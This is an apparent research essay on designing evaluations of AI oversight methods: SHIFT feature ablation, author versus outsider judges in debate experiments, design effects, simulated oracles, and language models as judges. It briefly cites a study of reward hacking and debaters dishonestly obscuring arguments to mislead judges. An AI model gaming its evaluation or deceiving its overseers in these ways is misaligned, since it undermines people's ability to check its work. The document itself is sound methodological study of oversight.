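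For the conference version, Marks and colleagues added a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. Many of its layers worked about equally well on the training task, so the authors used the balanced set to pick the layer where the original classifier generalised worst. They say they wanted the most room for improvement. This choice inflates the gain over the original classifier, though it gives SHIFT no obvious advantage over the oracle. On this model, SHIFT raised profession accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0%, and retraining raised it to 95.0%, matching the oracle.

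### How much the judgement contributed

The authors took the match between SHIFT and the feature skyline as evidence that their judgements were good. On Pythia-70M both reached 88.5%, and SHIFT did better in the worst group, 76.0% to 62.9%. But both methods switched off 55 features from the same list of 67, so they must have had at least $55+55-67=43$ in common. On Gemma-2-2B, the authors judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant, so the overlap must have been at least 40. The few features outside the overlap may still matter a great deal, but so much unavoidable overlap makes the skyline a weak test of a person's ability to tell relevant features from irrelevant ones.

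The high share of irrelevant features also means that someone who marked every feature irrelevant, without reading any, would agree with the authors on 82% of the Pythia features and 93% of the Gemma features. The paper reports no result for switching off the whole list. The classifier would still have the features below the threshold and the part of the activations that the dictionaries miss. If it did nearly as well after retraining, the automatic step that produced the list would account for most of the method's success.

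Marks and colleagues included a control with the same number of randomly selected features, and it changed almost nothing. They do not say whether these features came from the list or from the full dictionaries. The tiny effect suggests they came from the full dictionaries, where most features have little to do with any given biography. If so, the control shows that the list matters but is a weak test of the judging. Selecting features at random from the 67 on the list would have tested the judging.

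### Deleting the gendered words

In a March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Tim Hua argued that the task was too easy (*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*). Ten of the 55 features came from the embedding, the model's first step, which converts each word or word fragment into numbers before the model takes any context into account. Switching off only these ten gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, close to the result of switching off all 55. Hua was repeating a finding from an appendix to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024).

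He then left out the autoencoders, deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, and trained a new classifier on the male professors and female nurses. Its accuracy was 93.7% on balanced data and 89.2% in the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With another language model, a classifier that used only the embeddings reached 92.7% after the same deletion, compared with 89% for the corresponding oracle, which was trained on balanced data.

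The comparison is less even than these figures suggest. Hua obtained 93.7% with activations from an early layer of Pythia-70M. With the layer that Marks and colleagues used, word deletion gave 86.5%, compared with 93.1% for SHIFT with retraining. Hua does not explain how he chose the early layer, and if he chose it by its score on balanced data, the 93.7% is somewhat inflated. Switching off only the 45 features beyond the embedding also helped, giving 84% overall, though just 58.5% in the worst group. Still, a few lines of code that delete words such as "she" and "Mrs" came close to a method that requires training a set of autoencoders, which is strong evidence that the test was easy.

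Hua objected to the data set, which he considered too simple for judging SHIFT or similar methods, but he did not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. A commenter under his post agreed, and worried that SHIFT might work here only because it amounts to deleting gendered words. The commenter added, as a lesser point, that SHIFT can expose a cue nobody has noticed, whereas a person must already know about a cue to delete the words that carry it.

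In a separate online discussion, Samuel Marks, the first author, wrote that he was impressed that someone who already knows the spurious cue can remove it without labelled examples that separate gender from occupation. He did not consider finding the cue the main achievement, and he was not sure interpretability was useful for finding it. He said the success of word deletion made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder tasks, but he did not think it undermined the idea behind the method.

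The authors' knowledge of the cue affects these two claims differently. If SHIFT is a way to remove a known cue, the overseer is supposed to know it, so masking would serve no purpose. Word deletion is then a fair competitor because it uses the same knowledge, and it does about as well on this task. If SHIFT is also a way to find an unknown cue, the overseer must not know the cue in advance, and word deletion is not a competitor because it requires knowing the cue. The authors did know it, so the experiment supports Marks's narrower claim much better than the one in the paper.

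Later uses of the same data have mostly moved away from human judgement. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) selected features with the skyline method, and *SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for autoencoders, following earlier work that could use a language model as the judge. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (June 2026) still used the test with male professors and female nurses, with SHIFT as a baseline. Automatic selection can show whether the features separate gender from occupation, but not whether a person who has not been told about gender would notice it.

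### A masked rerun

There are good reasons to think such a person would have noticed. According to Marks and colleagues, many of the 67 features detected gendered pronouns or names, and only a few responded to occupation. The outside raters found the most influential features easy to interpret. A masked judge might therefore have done as well as the authors. But every judge knew the cue, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether knowing it improved the result.

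A rerun could easily settle the question, since the classifier, data and autoencoders are public. The organisers would recruit 24 people who can read feature displays and are not on the team, and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups would see the same 67 features in random order, with the same example passages and promoted words but without the earlier labels. The organisers would tell both groups that the classifier distinguishes professors from nurses, and ask them to mark each feature as relevant or irrelevant. They would tell only one group that every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman.

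"Relevant" has to be defined carefully, because a masked judge could reasonably keep a feature for "she" on the grounds that most nurses are women. Telling judges not to rely on stereotypes would prevent this but reveal the cue. A safer instruction for both groups is to keep a feature only if it responds to what a person does, has studied or has produced at work. Afterwards, each judge would write down what, if anything, the classifier had wrongly relied on. Only then would they report whether they already knew of SHIFT or this data set, because that question could serve as a hint. The organisers would have to decide beforehand to exclude anyone who recognised the experiment, and that could be a fair number of people in this field.

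A program would then switch off the features that each judge had marked irrelevant, test the classifier on the balanced set, retrain it and test it again, giving two accuracy figures for each judge. The difference between the groups would estimate how much knowing the cue improves accuracy. Comparing the informed outsiders with the authors' 88.5% would also give a rough idea of whether the authors' expertise or hopes added anything more, though that figure comes from only one team.

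At a minute and a half per feature, each judge would need about 100 minutes, or 40 hours of paid work for all 24. If accuracy varied between judges with a standard deviation of five points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about four points either way, which is precise enough to tell whether knowing the cue accounts for a large part of a 26.6-point gain. Gender is among the first things that many people would suspect in an occupation classifier, so success by the masked group would support the claim about unknown cues only for cues as obvious as this one.

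Before recruiting anyone, the organisers should switch off all 67 features, retrain the classifier and test it, and then do the same with random sets of 55 of them. If these classifiers also reached about 93%, the judges' decisions would make little difference on this task, and the organisers would need a harder one.

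## Choosing the overseers and deciding how many are needed

A team that tests an oversight method can do the overseeing itself, as in the SHIFT experiments, or use colleagues, hired experts, crowdworkers or the method's intended users. These groups differ in what they know about the study, what they hope it will find and how many people the team can get. Hundreds of judgements in a study may come from only a handful of people.

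### What each group knows, wants and costs

| Overseers | What they know | What they want | What they cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | The hypothesis, the tool's weak points and often the faults | A positive result | No wages, but a lot of research time |
| Colleagues | The field, and often the hypothesis from talks and conversations | To be helpful | Favours, which soon run out |
| Hired experts | The subject, but little about the study beyond their instructions | Pay and further work | The highest wages, plus screening and training |
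| Crowdworkers | Usually little about the subject or about AI | Pay, and to finish quickly | Low wages, plus checks on quality |
| Intended users | Their own work and the errors that matter in it | A tool that helps them | Slow recruitment, especially of busy professionals |

Hired experts can be quite affordable. For *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), researchers paid 23 Upwork freelancers $25 an hour to grade essays that a language model had revised repeatedly. All were native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities. They first graded trial essays of known quality, some by a professional essayist and some by middle-school pupils. In the study itself, three people graded each essay, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay or the conversation that had produced it. The researchers could hardly have graded the essays this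 blindly, since they had set up those conversations.

Screening needs a standard that does not depend on the method under test, such as essays of known quality. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) instead screened people by how much they agreed with one another. Six graduate students, paid about $15 an hour, worked through 101 pilot examples, and the researchers invited the three who agreed most to do the full study. One of the three could not continue, so the researchers took the next-best group. Six people can form 20 trios, so the best trio's agreement was probably partly luck, and people can also agree because they make the same mistake. Choosing overseers for a debugging study by how well they did with its own tool would be worse, because the study would then measure the benefit only for people whom the tool happens to suit.

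Authors can still influence the judgements of people they hire, because those people need training. For *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad were trained in several stages to rate the output of language models. The team revised the instructions to deal with common errors, and the authors inspected some of the ratings and sent back corrections. Such training makes ratings more consistent partly by moving the annotators towards the authors' judgement. In a test of an oversight method, the authors should finish the training before data collection starts, use examples from outside the study, and train people in both conditions to the same standard.

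### Overseers in 15 debugging studies

Seven of the 15 interactive debugging studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed took feedback from participants the researchers had selected. These participants could include colleagues or even authors, whom the survey does not count separately.

Published descriptions are available for four of the seven studies. Three of these recruited students or local residents with little or no experience of machine learning, who were probably outsiders. The fourth recruited 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing, and this group could easily have included the researchers' colleagues. None of the four descriptions mentions an author among the participants. For the other three studies, the survey gives only hints. One used people who knew machine learning and another asked for feedback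 that takes some expertise, so colleagues are plausible in both.

One of the seven studies shows what researchers can learn from outsiders. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) had 74 local students and residents correct a program that labelled segments of interview transcripts. Each person tried two of the four versions of the debugging tool. Only one version led to a significant improvement over a program that learned from corrected labels alone. With that version, the program's score rose by 18% on average, but individual results ranged from a 33% loss to a 204% gain. With the other three versions, many of the participants' changes did more harm than good.

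Kulesza and colleagues would probably have missed this if they had used the tool themselves, because they knew how the program worked and which corrections would improve it. The result fits Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's advice that researchers test debugging methods with potential end users before deployment, and not only with simulations and crowdworkers.

### A debate experiment with authors among the judges

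In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used 19 people, including some of the paper's authors, as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. According to the paper's list of contributions, six of its seven authors debated and judged. Two of those six also did the statistical analysis, and four analysed the judges' errors.

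The questions tested understanding of science fiction stories, each about 28,000 characters long. A judge saw a question and two possible answers but never the story. In a debate, two people who had read the story each argued for a different answer. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation. After each round, the judge could comment or ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and chose whether to continue. In a consultancy, a single consultant had twice the space, so a judge could receive as much text per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues also ran both procedures with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

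| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

The difference between human debate and human consultancy was barely significant (p = 0.04). The percentages in the paper's error analysis imply 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. If one more debate had ended in a wrong verdict, the same test would have given p ≈ 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 21 points. With GPT-4, the study detected no difference between the two procedures.

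The experiment had several good safeguards. Debaters were randomly assigned the answers they defended. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, so judges could not carry knowledge of a story from one session to the next. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so the judge saw neither debater's latest speech until both had submitted. Participants could not see who else was in a session until they had filled in a feedback form afterwards.

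The judges' scoring rule was another safeguard:

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

Here $p$ is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Before the penalty for continuing, a judge scored −0.15 for giving the correct answer 90%, −1 for giving it 50%, and −3.3 for giving it 10%. With this rule, judges get the best average score by reporting what they believe. Participants competed on leaderboards for their average score in each role, but their hourly pay did not depend on it. The rule was the same in debates and consultancies, so it gave author-judges a reason to try hard in both.

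These safeguards could not mask the condition, because a judge always knows whether she is hearing one expert or two. Hiding names also conceals identity less well in a group of 19 people who write to each other for months and develop recognisable styles. The feedback form had a question about who else was in the session. The accuracy of those guesses would have been a useful check, but Michael and colleagues do not report it.

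The timing also complicates the comparison. Data collection ran from February to August 2023, but the team developed the consultancy condition only in June, and the set of participants changed over those months. By then the judges had much more practice with debates than with consultancies, which would favour debate. But they had also become more experienced with the stories and the interface, which would favour later sessions. Four of the authors also ran feedback sessions where the group discussed what had gone wrong and how to judge better, for example by pressing a consultant for more evidence. These discussions dealt mostly with consultancy and with GPT-4, so if they affected the comparison, they probably helped consultancy. They also gave the authors a way to influence how the outsiders judged.

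Michael and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and ran two checks. They first looked at whether sessions about the same story or question tended to end alike, and found little sign of it. They then fitted a model that allows for differences between judges:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_s+u_j+u_{sj})}}$$

In this model, $\beta_0$ sets the accuracy of an average judge in human debates, $\beta_s$ is the effect of condition $s$, $u_j$ is the general skill of judge $j$, and $u_{sj}$ is that judge's particular skill in condition $s$. The estimates were 1.8 for $\beta_0$ and −0.7 for the effect of human consultancy, so an average judge would be roughly 86% accurate in human debates and 75% accurate in human consultancy. The difference remained significant (p = 0.0487). The model adjusts for who judged, but not for who argued, when the session took place or whether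 the judge was an author.

The paper does not split the results by team membership, and a split might be inconclusive. If the 19 people had filled the roles at random and equally often, about 70% of the debates and 54% of the consultancies would have included at least one author. That would leave about 45 debates and 44 consultancies involving only outsiders, and the confidence interval for the difference between these two groups would extend about 17 points either way.

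There are some reasons to doubt that the authors produced the difference. As judges they did not know the answers, and judges in general spent more rounds on consultancies than on debates, so they do not seem to have neglected the consultancies. If authors judged 6/19 of the sessions in each condition and outsiders did equally well in both, the authors would have needed a gap of more than 30 points between the conditions to produce the overall result by their judging alone. They could also have affected the result by arguing, for instance if they were more inventive as dishonest consultants than as dishonest debaters. The results of the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues also favoured debate, and its judges were people recruited online, but its debaters were language models and its questions were quite different.

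### When authors can reasonably serve as overseers

Some claims need only one success. If someone uses a tool to find a fault she didn't already know about, that shows the tool can be used to find it. What she knew beforehand matters much more than whom she works for. The author-judges in the debate experiment had not read the stories, so their correct verdicts are reasonable evidence that a skilled judge can do well in debates. The SHIFT researchers already knew the spurious cue, so their success cannot establish that a person would discover it.

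Finding a failure can require even fewer people. Michael and colleagues describe trials at OpenAI in 2020, in which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran human debates about counterintuitive physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could confidently identify the faulty step. This problem, called obfuscated arguments, was worth reporting whether or not the debaters were representative of other people.

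A claim that one method is better than another is harder to support when authors serve as the overseers. The comparison requires overseers to try equally hard in both conditions, and authors have a stake in the difference. They may well be the most motivated people available, but their extra motivation helps only if it is equal in both conditions. Leaderboards and bonuses for accuracy can motivate outsiders without giving them a preference between methods.

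A better reason to use authors as overseers is their skill. A new method may need practice, and a test on untrained people could make a good method look useless. In the debate experiment, the better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of human debates, and the top two judged 36 debates between them without a mistake. Michael and colleagues do not say how many of these judges were authors. But the team recruited twelve experienced debaters from outside, so it could have run the whole experiment with skilled people who had no stake in the result. That would have cost more and taken longer, and the project took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

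Authors are most useful in pilots. Michael and colleagues tried their procedures on themselves before running full trials with the debate team. The pilots led them to have both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, to set the character limits, and to let judges ask questions. Without questions from the judge, debates were confusing and often ended too early, because the honest debater overestimated how convincing the argument was. Paying outsiders to discover such things would have been wasteful. A failed pilot is also quite informative, since a method that its own builders cannot get to work is unlikely to work for others. A successful pilot is much less informative, and its data should not be included in the final results.

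Two studies of language feedback show the move from using authors as overseers to using outsiders. In this method, a person comments on a model's summary of a text, and a model revises the summary accordingly. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), two authors wrote the comments. Two other authors evaluated the revised summaries, and one author judged how often the revisions followed the comments. In the main evaluation, therefore, nobody rated revisions based on their own comments, but everyone involved still had an interest in the method's success.

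*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) instead used experienced annotators from the data-labelling company Surge AI. They took an average of three minutes to write a comment and one minute to choose the better of two summaries. At the $25 an hour paid in the essay study, a thousand comments would cost about $1,270 in wages, a small expense for many teams if it removes an obvious doubt about the result.

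If a team must include authors as overseers in a comparison, they should serve equally often in both conditions and should not know the answers or faults. The team should record which sessions involved authors and decide beforehand to base the main result on outsiders.

### Why the overseer is a unit of sampling

The 250 human debates and consultancies came from 19 people, or about 13 sessions per person. We learn less about judges in general from 13 verdicts by one judge than from one verdict by each of 13 judges, because a good judge tends to be right repeatedly. The sample therefore has two levels, overseers and their judgements, and a study can have plenty of judgements but too few overseers.

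Suppose individual scores have variance $\sigma^2$, and a share $\rho$ of it comes from lasting differences between overseers. If an overseer makes $m$ judgements, the variance of her average score is

$$\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If all overseers were equally good, it would be $\sigma^2/m$. The factor in square brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of judgements by it gives the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative. With $m=13$ and $\rho=0.05$, the design effect is $1+12\times0.05=1.6$, so 250 sessions would be as informative as about 156 independent ones. A value of 0.05 is realistic here, since Michael and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.2 for general judging skill in their model, which gives $\rho\approx0.06$ on the model's own scale.

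More sessions with the same people cannot make up for a lack of overseers. As $m$ grows, the equivalent number of independent judgements approaches the number of overseers divided by $\rho$. Three overseers with $\rho=0.05$ are therefore never equivalent to more than 60 independent judgements, however many sessions they complete. The formula also assumes that the overseers are a random sample of the people who interest the researchers. Three authors acting as overseers are not such a sample, and the formula does not correct for the ways in which authors differ from everyone else.

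The design effect in this form applies when each judge serves in only one condition. If every judge serves in both equally often, general skill cancels out, because a good judge raises both averages. What remains is the variation in how much the method helps different judges. With $k$ judges who each complete $n$ sessions in each condition, the variance of the estimated benefit is

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(\omega^2+\frac{2s^2}{n}\right)$$

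where $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true benefit between judges and $s^2$ is the variance of a single verdict, about 0.16 when accuracy is near 80%.

Michael and colleagues estimated that judges' skill in human consultancy, relative to human debate, had a variance of 0.3. Near 80% accuracy, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in the benefit of debate. If the average benefit were 10 points and the benefit were normally distributed across judges, about one judge in eight would do worse with debate than with consultancy. With 13 sessions per judge, split evenly between the two conditions, this variation would raise the variance of the result by about 16%, compared with 60% in the design where each judge serves in only one condition. Their experiment fits neither formula exactly because participants judged different numbers of sessions in each condition.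 This is a good reason to prefer their model's p-value to the simpler test's, although such models can somewhat understate uncertainty with so few judges.

Researchers can use these figures to plan a study. The table gives the approximate number of judges needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, assuming a conventional two-sided test, $\rho=0.05$ and $\omega$ of 9 points.

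| Sessions per judge | Judges needed if each serves in both conditions | Total sessions | Judges needed if each serves in one condition | Total sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 570 | 74 | 740 |
| 20 | 32 | 640 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 19 | 760 | 38 | 1,520 |

By the same calculation, the debate experiment, with 250 sessions and 19 judges, had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of 10 points. It was therefore rather small for its purpose, even though it took months to run. Human debaters and consultants are also a sample, so a study that uses them needs a good number of them too.

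Using each judge in both conditions reduces the number of judges and sessions needed, but judges who see both procedures can easily guess what the study compares, and what they learn in one may carry over to the other. The order of the conditions should therefore vary at random between judges, which was impossible in the debate experiment because consultancy did not exist for the first few months. Recruiting more judges for fewer sessions each lowers the total number of sessions, but every new judge needs screening and training. If training takes as long as ten sessions, 57 judges with 10 sessions each would require the equivalent of 1,140 sessions, while 32 judges with 20 each would require 960 and 19 judges with 40 each would require 950. A team might reasonably choose 32 judges over 19, since the total is almost the same and it would learn more about how much the benefit varies from person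 to person.

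## Using simulations and language models as overseers

Researchers have replaced human overseers with oracles that always give the right correction, algorithms trained to do the overseer's task, and language models that follow written instructions. A program costs far less than 32 trained judges, and an experimenter's tone of voice cannot influence it. But the researcher still decides what information the program gets, how it answers, and which version of it to report.

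### Oracles that already know the fault

In three of the four debugging studies with simulated feedback that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed, researchers planted wrong labels in the training data for the simulated overseer to correct. An early example is Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which used a spam filter. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails. They ranked the emails with influence functions, which estimate how a model's predictions would change without a given training example. A simulated reviewer worked down the list and corrected every flipped label. Across 40 repeats, the reviewer repaired the data with fewer checks in this order than in a random order or one that began with the emails the model fitted worst.

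The experiment is good evidence about the ranking but not about human reviewers, because the simulated reviewer never made a mistake. *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback* (2017), on a system that turns questions into database queries, explicitly makes the same assumption in its simulations: "users are able to perfectly distinguish correct results from incorrect ones".

Suppose a real reviewer recognises a wrong label with probability $s$ and spoils a correct one with probability $f$. If she checks $k$ emails and a share $p$ of them have wrong labels, the net number of labels she repairs is

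$$k\,[\,ps-(1-p)f\,]$$

The oracle has $s=1$ and $f=0$. A reviewer with $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$ would gain nothing by checking emails at random, since she would spoil as many labels as she repaired. At the top of a good list, where perhaps half the labels are wrong, she would repair a net 40 per 100 emails, compared with the oracle's 50. If her error rates are the same for every ranking, she still makes more net repairs with the better one. But influential emails may also be unusual, and an unusual email with a correct label can easily look mislabelled.

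Human corrections are noisy, especially from non-experts. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) points out that mistakes in correcting an explanation can do more damage than mistakes in a label, because corrections to explanations carry more information. Researchers still use flipped labels, however. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), one threshold caught almost 90% of the flipped labels on handwritten digits and flagged only 0.4% of the correct ones. On chest X-rays, flipped and correct labels were harder to separate. A human reviewer would presumably also make more mistakes on X-rays, so the oracle is less realistic where the method is weaker.

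An oracle gives a rough upper limit on what a method can achieve. If a method fails even with perfect feedback, there is little point in recruiting people to test it.

### Algorithms trained on the explanations

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed a simulated overseer that has to work out the answer. The researcher generates many questions, each containing what a human participant would see, and attaches the correct answers. She then trains a machine-learning model, called the agent, on some of these questions and tests it on new ones. She uses a separate agent for each explanation method. If an agent is accurate, the explanation contains information that helps with the task.

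Chen and colleagues compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, the second was judging whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased, and the third was judging whether the model's training data contained a planted error. The researchers had created the error by replacing the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38.

The human results for forward simulation came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. Chen and colleagues ran the other two studies on Mechanical Turk, with 20 people in each condition. Each person answered 15 practice questions with feedback, then 15 test questions. For the first two tasks, the table gives the agents' accuracy after 16 examples, a similar amount of practice. For the third task, each question summarised 1,000 data points.

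| Task | Explanation shown | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors (a rule that guarantees the prediction, approximately) | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a feature | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP (a score for each feature's contribution) | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM (a model that adds up separate feature effects) | 53.5% | 45.7% |
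| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Planted data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (model's predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

Whenever an explanation gave the agent a large advantage, people did better with it too. In forward simulation, even the size of the benefit was similar, with LIME adding 12 points for the agent and 11 for people. But people were much less accurate than the agents overall, and Chen and colleagues warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict a person's or relying on small differences between agents.

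The agreement is encouraging, but the simulations and the human studies were not fully independent. Chen and colleagues used their simulation results to decide how many data points to show participants in the third task. In the second task, they expected LIME to do better than SHAP, and they chose a narrow range of artificial data to make the task hard without a useful explanation. These choices are reasonable, but a different team might have made others. Chen and colleagues also mention an earlier simulation in which one model learned to imitate another with the help of explanations. Its results differed significantly from those of the human study its authors ran.

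Training on correct answers also teaches an agent what kind of fault to look for. In the third task, about half of the agent's training examples contained the planted error and were labeled as such. Kaur and colleagues had earlier given SHAP and GAM to 11 data scientists, who had to suggest possible errors themselves, and only four mentioned this one. A trained agent is therefore useful for screening explanations when the type of fault is known, but it cannot show that a person would discover an unknown one.

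### A language model in place of SHIFT's human judges

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to automate the human step of SHIFT. Two of the four authors, Can Rager and Samuel Marks, had also worked on the original SHIFT experiment.

For each feature, the language model was given the five passages from a sample of 10,000 web texts that activated the feature most, and the five words the feature promoted most. It was prompted to score from 0 to 4 how strongly the feature was related to each concept on a list. In the worked example, the list was gender and seven occupations. The prompt therefore showed that gender was of interest, but it did not mention a classifier or describe gender as a spurious cue. A program then switched off the influential features that the language model had scored as unrelated to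 the concept the researchers wanted to keep.

This masking is only partial, because having gender on the list gives a feature for "she" an obvious category. Without gender on the list, the model might have scored that feature as distantly related to nurses, and the program would then have kept it. Karvonen and colleagues do not report a run without gender on the list, so the effect of including it is unknown.

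The researchers also labelled 60 examples by hand, looked at where the model disagreed with them, and revised the prompt. Agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Kappa is $(p_o-p_e)/(1-p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the researchers and the model had each called half the features related to a concept, these values would correspond to agreement on 72% and 79% of features. Agreement on new examples may well be lower, because the prompt was tuned on these 60. The tuning also moved the model's judgements towards those of the researchers, who knew the cue.

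Karvonen and colleagues compared this procedure with the feature skyline, which selects features using gender labels instead of a judge. The language model judged most of the skyline's features interpretable, and the researchers considered the skyline a good, faster proxy for SHIFT. They do not report how many features the two methods had in common, so we cannot tell how closely the judge's choices matched those made with gender labels. They report a correlation of 0.81 between the autoencoders' final scores with and without the judge's filter, which suggests that the judge had only a limited effect on which autoencoders scored well.

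The researchers also chose which signal to treat as the fault. On Gemma-2-2B, the classifiers relied mainly on profession, so the researchers reversed the task and removed profession to improve gender classification.

Repeating the test with a fully masked prompt would take little work, but a newer model may have been trained on text about SHIFT. Leaving gender out of the prompt would not mask such a model, so a new data set with an unpublished cue would be safer.

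### Language models as judges of debates

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest early experiment of this kind. The experiment used four language models as judges and Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and consultant. It covered nine sets of questions and took about five million model calls. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks.

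Whether debate was better than no help depended on the judge. On text questions where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were less accurate with a debate, GPT-3.5 was more accurate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. A team that tested only one of these judges could have concluded that debate helps, harms or makes no difference. Changes to the prompt, such as adding examples, had little effect.

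These models are now obsolete, and Kenton and colleagues used no human judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites experiments with both human and model judges in which debate did better than consultancy, so models can help compare the two methods. They seem less reliable for measuring how much debate helps, since in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people but not weaker AI models.

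### How prompts and models change the conclusions

More recent studies have varied the judge systematically. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 judges. Each judge marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions and could see the correct answers. The judges' accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%, but most of the reference verdicts used to measure it came from the judges' own majority vote.

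The types of error varied much more. Accepted wrong answers made up 81% of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. At the average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes 21 errors, so it would accept about 17 wrong answers with the shortest prompt and 11 with the longest. Changing the model made an even bigger difference. Studies of oversight should therefore report missed errors and false alarms separately, because two judges with the same accuracy can accept very different numbers of wrong answers.

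Such differences can change a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrases of each prompt, a researcher could make 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect look significant, though this figure doesn't show how often researchers do so. Even without deliberate selection, the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses. These errors were more often missed effects than false positives.

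Simulated participants have similar problems. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated a published simulation with 66 alternative settings. The correlation between the patterns of association in the simulated and human data ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. But in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated groups matched the direction of the human effect in five of six comparisons. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, also reproduced several effects in the right direction, but the size of the effects varied between models. Simulations may therefore be good enough for choosing which oversight method to test on people, but not for estimating how much it helps them.

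### Writing and testing the instructions

The main advantage of an automated overseer is that a referee can read its instructions and rerun them. Human studies could benefit from this too. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a published study into a program and runs it with simulated participants. Twelve social scientists each tried the tool on a study they knew and reviewed a total of 98 issues it had flagged, such as missing or conflicting details. Liu and colleagues recommend using simulated participants to check procedures and prototype studies, not to replace human evidence.

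If the model is the overseer, its prompt should not reveal the fault or the result the researchers hope for. Ideally, someone who doesn't know the fault writes the prompt and tunes it on different faults. If the model instead predicts what a human overseer would do, hiding the experimental design from it can cause errors. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked models whether shoppers would buy a product at various prices. When the prompt gave only the price, a higher price also led the model to treat competing products as more expensive, so the simulation changed more than the product's own price.

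In a later revision, Gui and Toubia told the models that the price was random and that the shopper did not know this. Prediction errors fell by 1% to more than 60%, depending on the model. By analogy, researchers who use a model to predict how people will use a debugging tool should tell it that they assigned the tool at random and that participants don't know about the fault, but they don't need to tell it which result they expect.

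The team should also vary the model and the wording. Even a thousand verdicts from one model come from a single overseer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend combining two or three models. In their rating tasks, combining three reduced the average deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistering the configuration and reporting every combination of model and prompt tested. If a team tried 12 independent combinations on a method with no effect, it would have a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. Real combinations are not fully independent, which lowers the risk, but the team should still choose its main analysis before seeing any results and record the exact version of each model.

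Simulated overseers still need to be compared with people. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a simulated user that corrects coding agents, and a test of it on 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers. When a researcher made a correction, the simulated user identified the preference behind it only about 67% of the time. An overseer like this would be useful for trying out an interface, but it would miss much of what the researchers cared about.

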